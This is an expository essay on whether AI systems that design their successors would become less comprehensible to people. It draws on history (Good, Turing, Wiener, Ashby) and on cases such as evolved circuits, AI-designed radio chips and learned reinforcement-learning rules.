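# The argument that machines designed beyond human comprehension will design ever less comprehensible machines

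## The argument, its premises and its terms

Since the 1960s, scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the possibility of a machine that designs a better machine, which then designs a better one still. Computer scientists call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. One version of the idea adds that the machines might become harder and harder for humans to understand. Humans outwit chimpanzees and other primates in ways those animals cannot understand, and a machine might one day outwit humans in the same way. Engineers already build machines whose workings they cannot explain, so they might build one that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine might build another that is even further beyond human understanding, and so on with no obvious end.

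For decades, recursive self-improvement was a topic for speculation. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how quickly that changed. Several companies now pursue it openly, including a start-up named Recursive, and some of the people involved are asking whether anyone should start the process at all.

### The five premises

In full, the argument needs five premises:

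1. Humans prevail over other primates because humans are more intelligent, and the other primates cannot comprehend how humans do it.
2. A machine could exceed humans in the same way.
3. People already build things they do not comprehend, and they can build a machine that designs machines better than they do.
4. That machine can design a successor that is better again and less comprehensible.
5. Nothing stops the step from repeating.

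Premises 1 and 2 make up the primate analogy, which Vinding (2020) calls deceptive in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. They concern the kind of gap that could open between people and a machine. Even if both are true, it does not follow that anyone can build a machine that opens such a gap.

Premise 3 is meant to supply that ability. It combines two independent claims, that people can make a machine they do not understand and that they can make one superior to themselves, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. A programmer can train a small network to read handwritten digits without being able to explain how it tells a 4 from a 9, but the network is no cleverer than the programmer. The designers of a pocket calculator understand it completely, though it is far better than they are at long division.

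Premise 4, the recursive step, has the same double form. A better design is often more complicated than the one it replaces, but engineers also improve machines by simplifying them, which makes them easier to comprehend. The premise also requires a machine to design a machine better than itself, which is more than carrying out the construction of one. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave a commercial AI system one short instruction to train as large a language model as it could in its computing environment, with no detail on how to proceed. The system trained a small model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements it tried several, with some success. The trial shows a machine carrying out the steps of construction, but the product was nowhere near as capable as the system that made it. Conitzer attributes much of that gap to the small scale of what the system could train there, and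 he expects that companies are already running the same exercise with far more resources.

Premise 5 turns a single step into a chain. This requires premise 4 to hold for every machine in the series, not only the first.

### What Good wrote

Most accounts of the idea go back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities "of any man however clever". Later writers mostly use the term superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". This would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, his term for rapid, self-reinforcing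 growth in machine intelligence, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good defined the machine as one that beats every person at every intellectual task. Machine design is one such task, so the machine will design better machines than people could have designed. "Better" here refers to performance. Good did not claim in this passage that the later machines would be harder to comprehend, either for people or for the machines that designed them. His proviso about control even presupposes some comprehension, since advice on how to control a machine is useless to people who cannot follow it. He also set his standard by the individual, "any man", which leaves open how the machine would compare with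 thousands of people working together.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good made remarks about understanding that are in tension with premise 3. He held that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to behave in ways "partly explicable" by a theory he was proposing about how groups of neurons work together. Its makers would therefore have at least a partial theory of what they had made. About the later machines, all designed by other machines, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Here he was doubting his ability to predict the designs, and a person who could not have predicted an invention may still understand it once it is explained, as students of electronics do with the transistor.

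The claim about comprehension therefore came into the argument from other sources. One was the comparison of humans with animals, which later writers took up. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), for example, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge likened the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Another source was the experience of programmers whose machines learned.

### Comprehending a design and predicting what it does

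In the five premises, comprehending a design means being able to explain why it works and to predict how a change to it would alter what it does. A mechanic who comprehends an engine can explain what the spark plugs are for and predict what will happen if someone sets the spark too early. Both abilities come in degrees. A thing is opaque to its maker when the maker can produce it and test it but does not comprehend it. The maker may learn from testing how well it performs on particular tasks and still be unable to explain why.

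People can comprehend a machine without being able to predict everything it does. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers knew how it chose its moves, because they had written it to search through possible continuations of the game and pick the move that led to the positions it scored highest. But they could not have predicted its next move in a hard position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. For the same reason, people who write a program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

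The programmers could, however, predict the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion entry, distinguishes the two kinds of prediction with a thought experiment. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but quite different expectations about how the game will go. When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should conclude that the move is good and that the game will go worse than expected for Deep Blue's opponent. The same unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An observer can thus know a good deal about the outcome of a stronger player's game without knowing its moves in advance, because the observer understands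 what sort of process selects them.

This gap between knowing a mechanism and knowing its output predates strong chess computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number not yet tried. Turing understood the program because he had written it, but it was impenetrable to anyone who saw only the replies. He also identified the mistaken assumption that makes such cases seem paradoxical, which is that "all consequences of a fact spring into the mind" along with the fact itself, when in reality working them out is most of the work.

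Turing also described the reverse case. He proposed that programmers write a simple "child machine" and teach it, instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind. He thought the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Parents and dog trainers are in that position. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, understood its mechanism but could not foresee its moves. Premise 3 is about the teacher's kind of ignorance, so the fact that nobody can foresee a strong chess program's moves does not support it.

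### How programmers train a network

Nearly all current AI systems are descendants of the child machine. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a chess position or part of a sentence, into an output, such as a move or the next word. Adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in a large network, determine how much each intermediate result counts towards the next. Programmers write the arithmetic but do not choose the weights, which start at random values. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and goes on to the next example. After enough rounds, the network can do the task. Its makers comprehend the training procedure, but that procedure does not explain what the resulting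 weights do.

A much simpler version existed in the 1950s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described machines that played checkers by scoring each possible move on a list of weighted factors, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces could move. From time to time the machine stopped playing, worked out which weights would best have matched the games won as against the games lost, and adopted them. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener, a mathematician who had founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, concluded that such methods remove from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its results. His checkers player was still fairly legible, because a person had drawn up its list of named factors, whereas a modern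 network develops its own unnamed factors in training.

Researchers can sometimes work out part of what training has produced. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero trains a neural network on games it plays against itself. During those games a search procedure, guided by the network, explores possible continuations and chooses the moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its preferences among moves better match how much the search explored each one, and its forecast of the result better matches how the game ended. This process is public, but how the finished network picks a move is a research problem. Earlier work had partly answered it by showing that the network internally represents moves that lie ahead in the game and uses them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether this look-ahead settles what the network plays. They read off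 the move the network would favour after each of its 15 layers of computation. In 8,648 puzzle positions, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output favoured a different, usually quieter, move, even though the look-ahead was working normally.

The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They tested this by pushing the network's internal activity away from safety, which restored the winning move in 71.7% of the cases. By the definition above, this is partial comprehension, because the researchers had an explanation and predicted the effect of a change. The case also shows the risk of mistaking part of a mechanism for the whole. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly expected the network to play the winning move thousands of times.

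### Not yet, not alone, and not ever

People fail to comprehend things for different reasons, and the argument changes its force depending on which reason applies.

Some things about these machines are not understood yet but could be. Leela's designers modelled its training on that of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing itself, with no human games to learn from. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many ordinary human chess concepts can be reconstructed from the network's internal activity, along with roughly when in training each appeared and in which layers. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. The researchers extracted some from the network, collected positions that illustrated them, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study these. All four did better afterwards.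 The sample was small, and learning some of the network's chess doesn't explain why its weights produce that chess. Still, people were able to learn part of a skill that exceeds any human's, which is hard to reconcile with the view that superhuman machines are incomprehensible.

A group can comprehend some things that are too large for one person. Nobody comprehends every part of an airliner, but each part has engineers who do, and other engineers comprehend how the parts fit together. Between them they can explain why the aircraft flies and what a proposed change would do to it. Modern industry consists largely of such objects, so an engineer's admission that no single person understands a system is not by itself evidence for premise 3.

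A thing is beyond understanding in principle when no group of people could comprehend it, however much time, teaching and equipment they had. The primate analogy suggests this condition, since no amount of schooling would teach a chimpanzee the theory of the transistor. People disagree about whether anything is beyond humans in this way. According to the thesis of the universality of human understanding, nothing is, because people with language, mathematics, computation and enough time can understand whatever can be understood. Conitzer is unsure of this thesis, and in the most extreme of the three levels of outcome he distinguishes, machines leave people behind conceptually. The dispute is hard to settle by experience, because nobody today can tell a thing that will never be comprehended from one that somebody will comprehend in fifty years.

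Wiener allowed in 1960 that people can perhaps, in principle, comprehend the behaviour of any machine they make "sooner or later". But he added that comprehension might not arrive "within any given number of years or generations", and that criticism of a machine may have no effect if it arrives long after the machine has acted. This problem is worse for a chain of machines. If people need ten years to comprehend each new machine and a successor appears every year, every machine is comprehensible, but the backlog grows by nine years with each one. The argument therefore requires only that machines are designed faster than people can comprehend them, even if people could eventually comprehend each one.

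### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from the five premises, often without separating them. The first is that the machines become less and less comprehensible to people, with each successor harder to explain than the machine before it. The second is that each designing machine does not comprehend its own successor, just as people did not comprehend the first machine.

Whether each machine is harder for people to understand than the last is a separate question from whether its own designer understands it. In one possible series, each machine works like an excellent engineer. It can explain every feature of its successor and foresee the effect of any change, but each successor uses ideas that take people longer to learn than the last ones did. In another, each machine produces the next by training, as people do at present, and ends up with a working network it cannot explain. The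 tenth machine in that series need not be more obscure to people than the second, since both may be large networks of a similar kind that yield to the same research methods.

Premise 4 covers only the growing distance between machines and people, since "less comprehensible" most naturally means less comprehensible to us. The conclusion about designers requires adding either that machines will keep making their successors by methods that leave the maker ignorant, or that a mind cannot comprehend a mind better than itself. The reasoning about Deep Blue does not prove the second addition, because it concerns only predicting actions. The same is true when Arbital extends it to agents that build their own successors, arguing that a designer cannot predict the exact actions of a successor smarter than itself. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they comprehended their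 machine.

If people can no longer understand the machines but each machine understands the one it designs, the designing machine could examine a new design, explain parts of it, and predict what a change would do. People would then have to decide whether to trust its report. If the designing machine doesn't understand the new design either, there may be no one who can explain it.

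## Technologies whose makers do not understand them

People made things they did not understand long before computers. Brewers, for example, made beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive. The first half of premise 3 is therefore true, but how much it supports the argument depends on what these makers did not know and how they succeeded anyway.

### Tradition

The people who developed the kayak, a sophisticated piece of engineering, had no written theory of mechanics. They may have worked out why each feature helped. Or each generation may have copied the previous generation's boats and kept the occasional change that made a boat better, so that the design improved over centuries although nobody could explain why it worked. Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and technique that build up in this way beyond what one individual could invent.

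In an experiment published in 2019, researchers in Lille, France, tested whether people could improve a device by copying earlier designs and keeping the better ones, without understanding the device any better. The device was a wheel with four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel rolled on its axle down a sloping track about a metre long. Students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster, then passed their last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain.

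The wheel picks up speed more easily when its weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start when the top and right-hand weights are further out, because of where that puts the centre of mass. These two effects determine the wheel's speed, so the best arrangement is a compromise between them. To test the predictive half of comprehension, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels after the five attempts and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that both would be equally fast.

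The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first students' last attempt to 145.7 after five students, and the best possible speed was about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. The first student in each chain got 4.6 of the ten pairs right on average, and the fifth got 4.5. Random guessing would have scored 3.3. Students who had studied physics or engineering did no better than the rest.

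The researchers also ran 14 chains in which each student could leave a written theory of up to 340 characters, but the wheels improved no faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both quantities. Compared with students who had no theory, those who inherited a theory about one quantity were better at predicting its effects and worse at predicting the effects of the other, perhaps because the theory led them to try a narrower range of wheels.

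The experiment shows that a design can get much better while its makers' understanding stays poor, but it is weaker evidence that understanding contributes nothing. The students tended to put the centre of mass in a useful place, and this rough sense of how objects move must have saved them many bad attempts. Five attempts and a short note also give a person little chance to learn, whereas a boatbuilder has decades of practice and an apprentice to talk to. The researchers, unlike the students, could explain the wheel with two quantities from a mechanics textbook.

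### Evolutionary search

A computer can run the same process without students. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit that Thompson produced this way at the University of Sussex. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. Thompson used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time, and confined the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these cells did.

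The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two tones. It then copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from the old population, favouring parents with high scores. It usually mixed the bits of two parents, and it flipped two or three bits at random in each new string. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, running unattended while he worked on a different project.

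Many people had thought the task impossible, because the circuit had no clock or other component for measuring time. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of each tone lasts on the order of 100,000 times as long. None of the first 50 strings could do the task at all. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

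Thompson had all 1,800 bits that defined the circuit and could draw its wiring diagram, but he did not know how it measured time. By holding cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, he found that the circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Human engineers prevent such interactions by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other, because otherwise they could not follow their own design. The breeding program selected circuits only by their score, so nothing kept the interactions out.

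The result was fragile. The best string scored about 7% lower in a different region of the same chip. When he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to falter. It was perfect only within the range of about ten degrees that had occurred during the run.

He and a colleague later studied the circuit again using logic diagrams, simulations and measurements of its internal signals. They found that the unconnected cells lie beside or on the paths of signals whose timing is critical, so freezing the cells disturbs the delays. They could only partly explain how the circuit measured time. During each high part of the incoming wave, the whole circuit came to rest within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the wave's dropping again, the output depended on how long it had been high, so some trace of the duration must have persisted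 while the circuit showed no activity. They could explain in detail how the rest of the circuit amplified this trace into a clean output, but they could not identify the trace itself. They guessed that electric charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the chip. A simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy they built from separate components.

The two people who studied the circuit could still answer the question that would matter most to anyone using it, which is whether it might suddenly misbehave after working well for a long time. They judged this very unlikely, because every cycle of the wave returns the circuit to the same resting state. Their partial understanding was enough to answer that question. But the search had run unattended, while the explanation took two people's attention and was still incomplete for a circuit of 32 cells. An imbalance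 like this would produce a backlog of unexplained machines.

### Radio chips

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radars, contain small metal structures that filter, split or combine those signals. Engineers usually build these structures from textbook shapes. In 2024 a group at Princeton led by Kaushik Sengupta described an AI system that designed them from scratch, in shapes that look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. According to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, the system took hours to do work that had taken skilled designers weeks. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarising a later essay by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best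 silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Surrey used a similar method to design a simple filter, described in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026). They divided a small square of circuit board into 13 by 13 tiles, each either metal or bare. A conventional simulator calculated how 100,000 random patterns would respond to signals of different frequencies. Rotating and mirroring the patterns turned these into 400,000 examples, which the researchers used to train a neural network to predict a pattern's response directly. The network's average error was 3.2% on patterns held back for checking. A genetic algorithm, the kind of breeding program that produced the tone circuit, then searched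 for a pattern with the desired response, using the network to evaluate candidates. The finished filter passed signals up to 7 GHz and cut those above 9.5 GHz to less than a hundredth of their power, in close agreement with the simulation.

The designers of such a filter know the physics, and they can predict the effect of changing any tile by running a simulation, but they cannot explain why this pattern works and others do not. This matters when something goes wrong, because a simulator can evaluate a proposed repair but does not show which repair to try. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) note that designers have no established way to find out why an optimization failed or why a manufactured chip performs differently from its design.

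Zhou and colleagues partly explained how their filter works by moving an optical probe over it and mapping its electric field. At frequencies the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, much as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off frequency, standing waves appeared, and above it the energy stayed close to the input. The patterns roughly resembled those of coupled lines and stubs, textbook components that nobody had given to the search program.

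Zhou and Sengupta gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 layouts written out as text and asked it to translate each into an equivalent circuit of ordinary components, which a designer can check and reason with. The model had no calculator or simulator. It got the connections right in all 22 layouts, but its numbers were less accurate. For the eight layouts that a genetic algorithm had designed, it predicted the general shape of the response but placed the features about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended operating frequency of five of them. The researchers then gave it seven designs that failed their specifications, allowing five simulations and 12 changed tiles for each design. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

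Sengupta's remark that humans cannot really understand such designs therefore needs qualifying. He and Zhou themselves say that hardly anyone had studied how the structures work. When people did, with a probe or the help of a language model, they made progress.

### Trained networks

The makers of a large neural network are in much the same position as Thompson with his 1,800 bits. They have every weight but cannot tell from the weights how the network arrives at a particular answer. The network is also vastly larger than Thompson's circuit of 32 working cells.

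Interpretability research tries to find out how neural networks produce their outputs. Its basic methods are to look for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, and to alter the activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. The work on Leela Chess Zero used both. Finding such patterns in large language models is difficult because a single unit usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers often respond by training a second network to re-express the activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can name many of these features and sometimes trace how several combine to produce an answer. But the second network reproduces the original activity only approximately, and an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next. Nobody can explain a whole large language model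 as well as an airliner's engineers can collectively explain the airliner.

By late 2026, researchers had found that leading language models could read the weights of neural networks and write weights that produce a specified behaviour. These findings gave Zhou and Sengupta the idea for their experiment. To write weights, a model first works out what program the network should carry out, then converts that program into weights. Whoever makes a network this way starts with an explanation of it, whereas in training the network comes first and any explanation comes later. The leading models themselves are still produced by training, without such a program.

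People who cannot explain how a technology works rely on its record of success. In *The Industrialization of Research*, the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) gives the example of chess engines, whose choices in complex positions even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain. "We trust the move because the engine wins, not because we understand it," he writes. He fears that scientists will treat AI-produced theories the same way, accepting accurate predictions without being able to argue about a theory, extend it, or know when it fails. Chess is an unusually favourable case for trusting results, because every game ends with an undisputed score and the rules never change. Past success is a poorer guide where results are slow to appear or conditions change, as they did for the tone circuit on a breezy evening.

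### A learning rule that nobody wrote

People usually at least write the training procedure, but in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had an automated search produce part of it. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, such as points in a video game. An agent needs an update rule, which determines how each experience changes its network. People normally write this rule as an equation. In DQN, a well-known example, a reader can see that the equation is meant to correct the agent's forecasts of its own future reward. If the agent expected 10 more points, then gained 1 and now expects 12, DQN raises the earlier forecast towards 13, or slightly less because it discounts later rewards.

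In DeepMind's system, DiscoRL, a neural network replaces the equation. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets towards which the agent's own network should move. The rule network's weights are random at first, and agents that use it learn nothing useful. The researchers ran many agents, each in its own game but all sharing the same rule network, and trained that network by the usual small adjustments to its weights to make the agents more successful. Training Disco103, the version produced from 103 games, took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on a range of benchmarks, and also worked well in games not used in the search.

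To leave room for ideas that nobody had thought of, Oh and colleagues had each agent make extra predictions with no assigned meaning. The rule network determines what these predictions come to represent. When the researchers examined them afterwards, they found that the predictions identified important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards, or how undecided the agent would be about its actions. This explains something about how the rule works, but a reader can learn much more about DQN from its equation.

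DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so anyone can inspect every number in the rule, but people could not work out from those numbers how it would behave in new circumstances. The search that found the rule had used agents that learned alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) carried out more than 1,800 runs to find out what happens when a learner using the rule has a partner that is also learning. In one short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07, but when the researchers paired the trained learner with its partner as it had been before training, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. The improvement had come from the partner and from habits that worked only between those two. Luo and Li trace part of the rule's behaviour among other learners to its failure to account for how its own learner's changes will alter what the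 partner learns next. The rule's opacity was only one reason for so many runs. They also had to test a hand-written rule, because people cannot predict from a readable equation how two learners will affect each other.

Researchers may be able to turn a learned rule of this kind into a readable formula. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes a method that records the rule's outputs for many inputs, then uses an evolutionary search to find a formula that gives nearly the same outputs. The search can favour formulas that are both accurate and simple. However, the paper reports that agents consistently learned better from the formula with the closest fit, regardless of its complexity. Researchers who want performance therefore have a reason to accept a less readable formula.

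### The black-box argument

AI Impacts, a research group, maintains a wiki of arguments about the dangers of AI. One entry, *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), starts from the kind of ignorance described above. Its first premise is that people have so far developed technology largely through understanding the relevant mechanisms. The second is that developers make current AI systems by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. The third is that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences, and the fourth is that these consequences may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. The conclusion is that very powerful technology that nobody understands is an unprecedented source of risk to humanity's survival.

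The claim about the history of technology is the weakest of the four. Grace and colleagues themselves list drug development as a counterexample, since it seems to involve much trial and error and little knowledge of mechanisms. Kayaks and bows are older counterexamples, and the wheel experiment shows how such things can improve without a correct theory. Experts in modern fields describe their own practice similarly. IEEE IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), a conference talk, calls traditional radio chip design "dominated by thumb rules and trial and error", and Oh and colleagues describe the invention of learning rules by hand as laborious trial and error, guided by experiment, theory and intuition. Both were presenting an automated alternative, so they had a motive to make the traditional method look haphazard. A radio engineer who works by rule of thumb also still knows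 what each part of the circuit is for, whereas nobody knew this about the tone circuit when it first worked.

The history is therefore mixed. Steam engines worked for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat engines, but physicists had worked out the nuclear chain reaction on paper before anyone built a reactor. The argument, however, needs its historical premise only to justify the word "unprecedented". Even if people have often made things they did not understand, the other three premises still give a reason to worry about making powerful ones.

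The cases here give some support to the claim that poorly understood systems misbehave more often. The tone circuit became unreliable outside the temperatures in which it had evolved, and Disco103 produced misleading gains once its learner had a partner that was also learning. Both problems appeared under conditions that the selection process had not covered. Traditional makers had some protection against such failures even without understanding their designs, because the designs changed slowly, many people used each version in all weathers, and a bad kayak endangered only the person in it. Drug companies get similar protection from trials that begin with a few volunteers. Thompson planned to test every candidate circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. Wide testing can substitute for understanding as long as the failures are small enough to learn from, but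 a very powerful system's failures might not be. Grace and colleagues also concede that their argument does not estimate the size of the risk, so it does not show that the danger to humanity as a whole is more than negligible.

### Variation and selection

The wheel, the tone circuit, the radio filter and the neural networks all came from producing variants and using a test of performance to decide which to keep. Neural network training fits this description more loosely, because a training program calculates which changes to make, whereas the program that bred the tone circuit flipped bits blindly. But training still relies on results, and the calculation neither requires nor produces an explanation of why the new weights are better.

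A maker who works in this way will not understand how the product works, whether it is brilliant or stupid, so this ignorance is no evidence that the product is more intelligent than its maker. A weighted wheel has no intelligence, and the tone circuit can do only one thing. Opacity does not guarantee better performance either. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, which people devised about a decade earlier, on six games and control tasks. The agents were smaller and trained for less time than DeepMind's. Disco103 did better than DQN on two of the six tasks and worse on four.

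The makers in these cases did not need to explain why a product worked in order to make it, and when they or others later looked for an explanation, they usually found part of one. None of the cases requires the reason given in the primate analogy, that the observer's mind is too limited to understand.

The makers did understand the procedure. The breeder of the tone circuit could justify his scoring formula and mutation rate, and the engineers who train a large network can explain each step of the training program. DiscoRL changes this, because the search improved part of the training procedure itself. Someone who trains an agent with Disco103 cannot fully explain the agent or the rule used to train it, but can still explain the search that produced the rule.

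## Whether a maker can build something that outdoes the maker

Premise 3 requires that people can make a machine that designs machines better than they do. A pocket calculator outdoes its designers, but only by quickly carrying out a method they already knew. The harder case is a machine with better judgement than anyone who worked on it. Many people have thought this impossible because they believed a maker cannot give a product what the maker lacks.

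### An old intuition about makers

The same intuition underlies the argument from design, which infers God's existence from the apparent design of living things. Ruse (2022), in *Darwin and Design*, traces the argument to Plato's *Phaedo* and describes its great influence in early nineteenth-century Britain, largely through William Paley's *Natural Theology*. Evolving Thoughts' *What actually is design* quotes Thomas Aquinas's classic statement that a thing without intelligence "cannot move towards an end" unless an intelligent being directs it. By this reasoning, the real source of any good move by a chess machine is its designer.

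Edgar Allan Poe went further in an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Yudkowsky (2016) recounts in *Mechanical Turk (example)* that Poe correctly concluded a person was hiding inside it, but also argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could ever play chess. With Charles Babbage's calculating machine in mind, Poe wrote that arithmetical calculations are "fixed and determinate", whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the one before.

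Seven years later, Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's next project, the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If she meant that a computer's instructions and inputs determine what it does, she was right about any machine of that kind. But the people who write the instructions may not foresee all their consequences, or be able to do the task as well as the machine.

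### Ashby's chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby examined the question in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already accepted that a chess computer might defeat its program's designer, in a 1950 article excerpted by Scientific American as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*. But a computer can do that through calculation alone, by examining more continuations than a person has time for. Ashby therefore barred his machine from winning by looking further ahead than its designer. If the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead.

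Under this restriction, the stronger player is the one who better judges the positions at the end of the look-ahead, for example whether an extra pawn makes up for an exposed king. Expert human players also depend on such judgements, which Wiener described as "strategic evaluations" that are essentially incomplete. If the designer writes his own judgements into the program, its evaluations will be no better than his, and he does not know what better judgements it would need to outplay him.

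Ashby's solution was to let the machine vary its way of playing at random and keep the variations that do well. Suppose the program scores positions with a list of weighted factors, as Wiener's checkers player did. The machine changes a few weights and plays the new version against the old. Most changes make its play worse, so it discards them, but it keeps any that improve its play and varies again from there. The designer only has to make the machine recognise checkmate, which a beginner can do, and does not need to know which weights are good.

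A designer who can't tell which version of a game-playing program is better can find out by having them play each other, but this takes many games. Suppose, ignoring draws, that a new version would win 55% of its games against the old one in the long run. In a match of 100 games, luck alone typically shifts the score by about five percentage points, so the result is weak evidence of which version is better. Over 1,000 games, luck shifts it by only about 1.6 points, and the improvement becomes clear. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* argues that a computer can be no better than its programmer if the programmer specifies all the good moves, but that it can be better if it also learns from its successes and failures.

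Ashby had been interested in such machines for some years. Greif (2018) quotes a 1946 letter in which Alan Turing told Ashby that a computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Turing added that he hoped to make his own machine do so.

Roger Conant reprinted Ashby's 1952 paper in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). In his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he summarizes its conclusion that the machine's true designer is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information. The extra skill therefore has a source, as the old intuition requires, but that source includes the environment as well as the maker. Darwin's answer to Paley has the same form, with random variation in place of the machine's changed weights and survival in place of the score.

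### Amplifying selection

The same chapter reprints Ashby's 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, which extends the idea beyond games. He treated all problem solving as the selection of a right answer from the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than 100,000 times a second. They spell out false equations just as readily, and the hard part is rejecting those.

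Ashby argued that a machine can select more than its designer did, because a small choice can set off a larger one. A critic might object that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who insists that no machine can give out more work than a person puts in. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without breaking the conservation of energy, because the small effort of shovelling releases the much larger energy of the coal. Similarly, someone who needs a plumber may decide to call Green instead of Brown, and a secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000. The first choice amounts to one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer, and the second to 15.6 bits.

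The example also shows the limits of the amplification. The secretary finds the number because somebody printed the directory, just as the factory runs because of energy already in the coal. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby stated the general rule that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information.

Ashby had built a modest working example, the Homeostat, which could solve only one problem. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, each with a needle that was supposed to rest at the centre. When the needles strayed, the machine changed its own settings until it found some that kept them steady. It drew the settings from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, so he neither foresaw nor chose the ones that worked.

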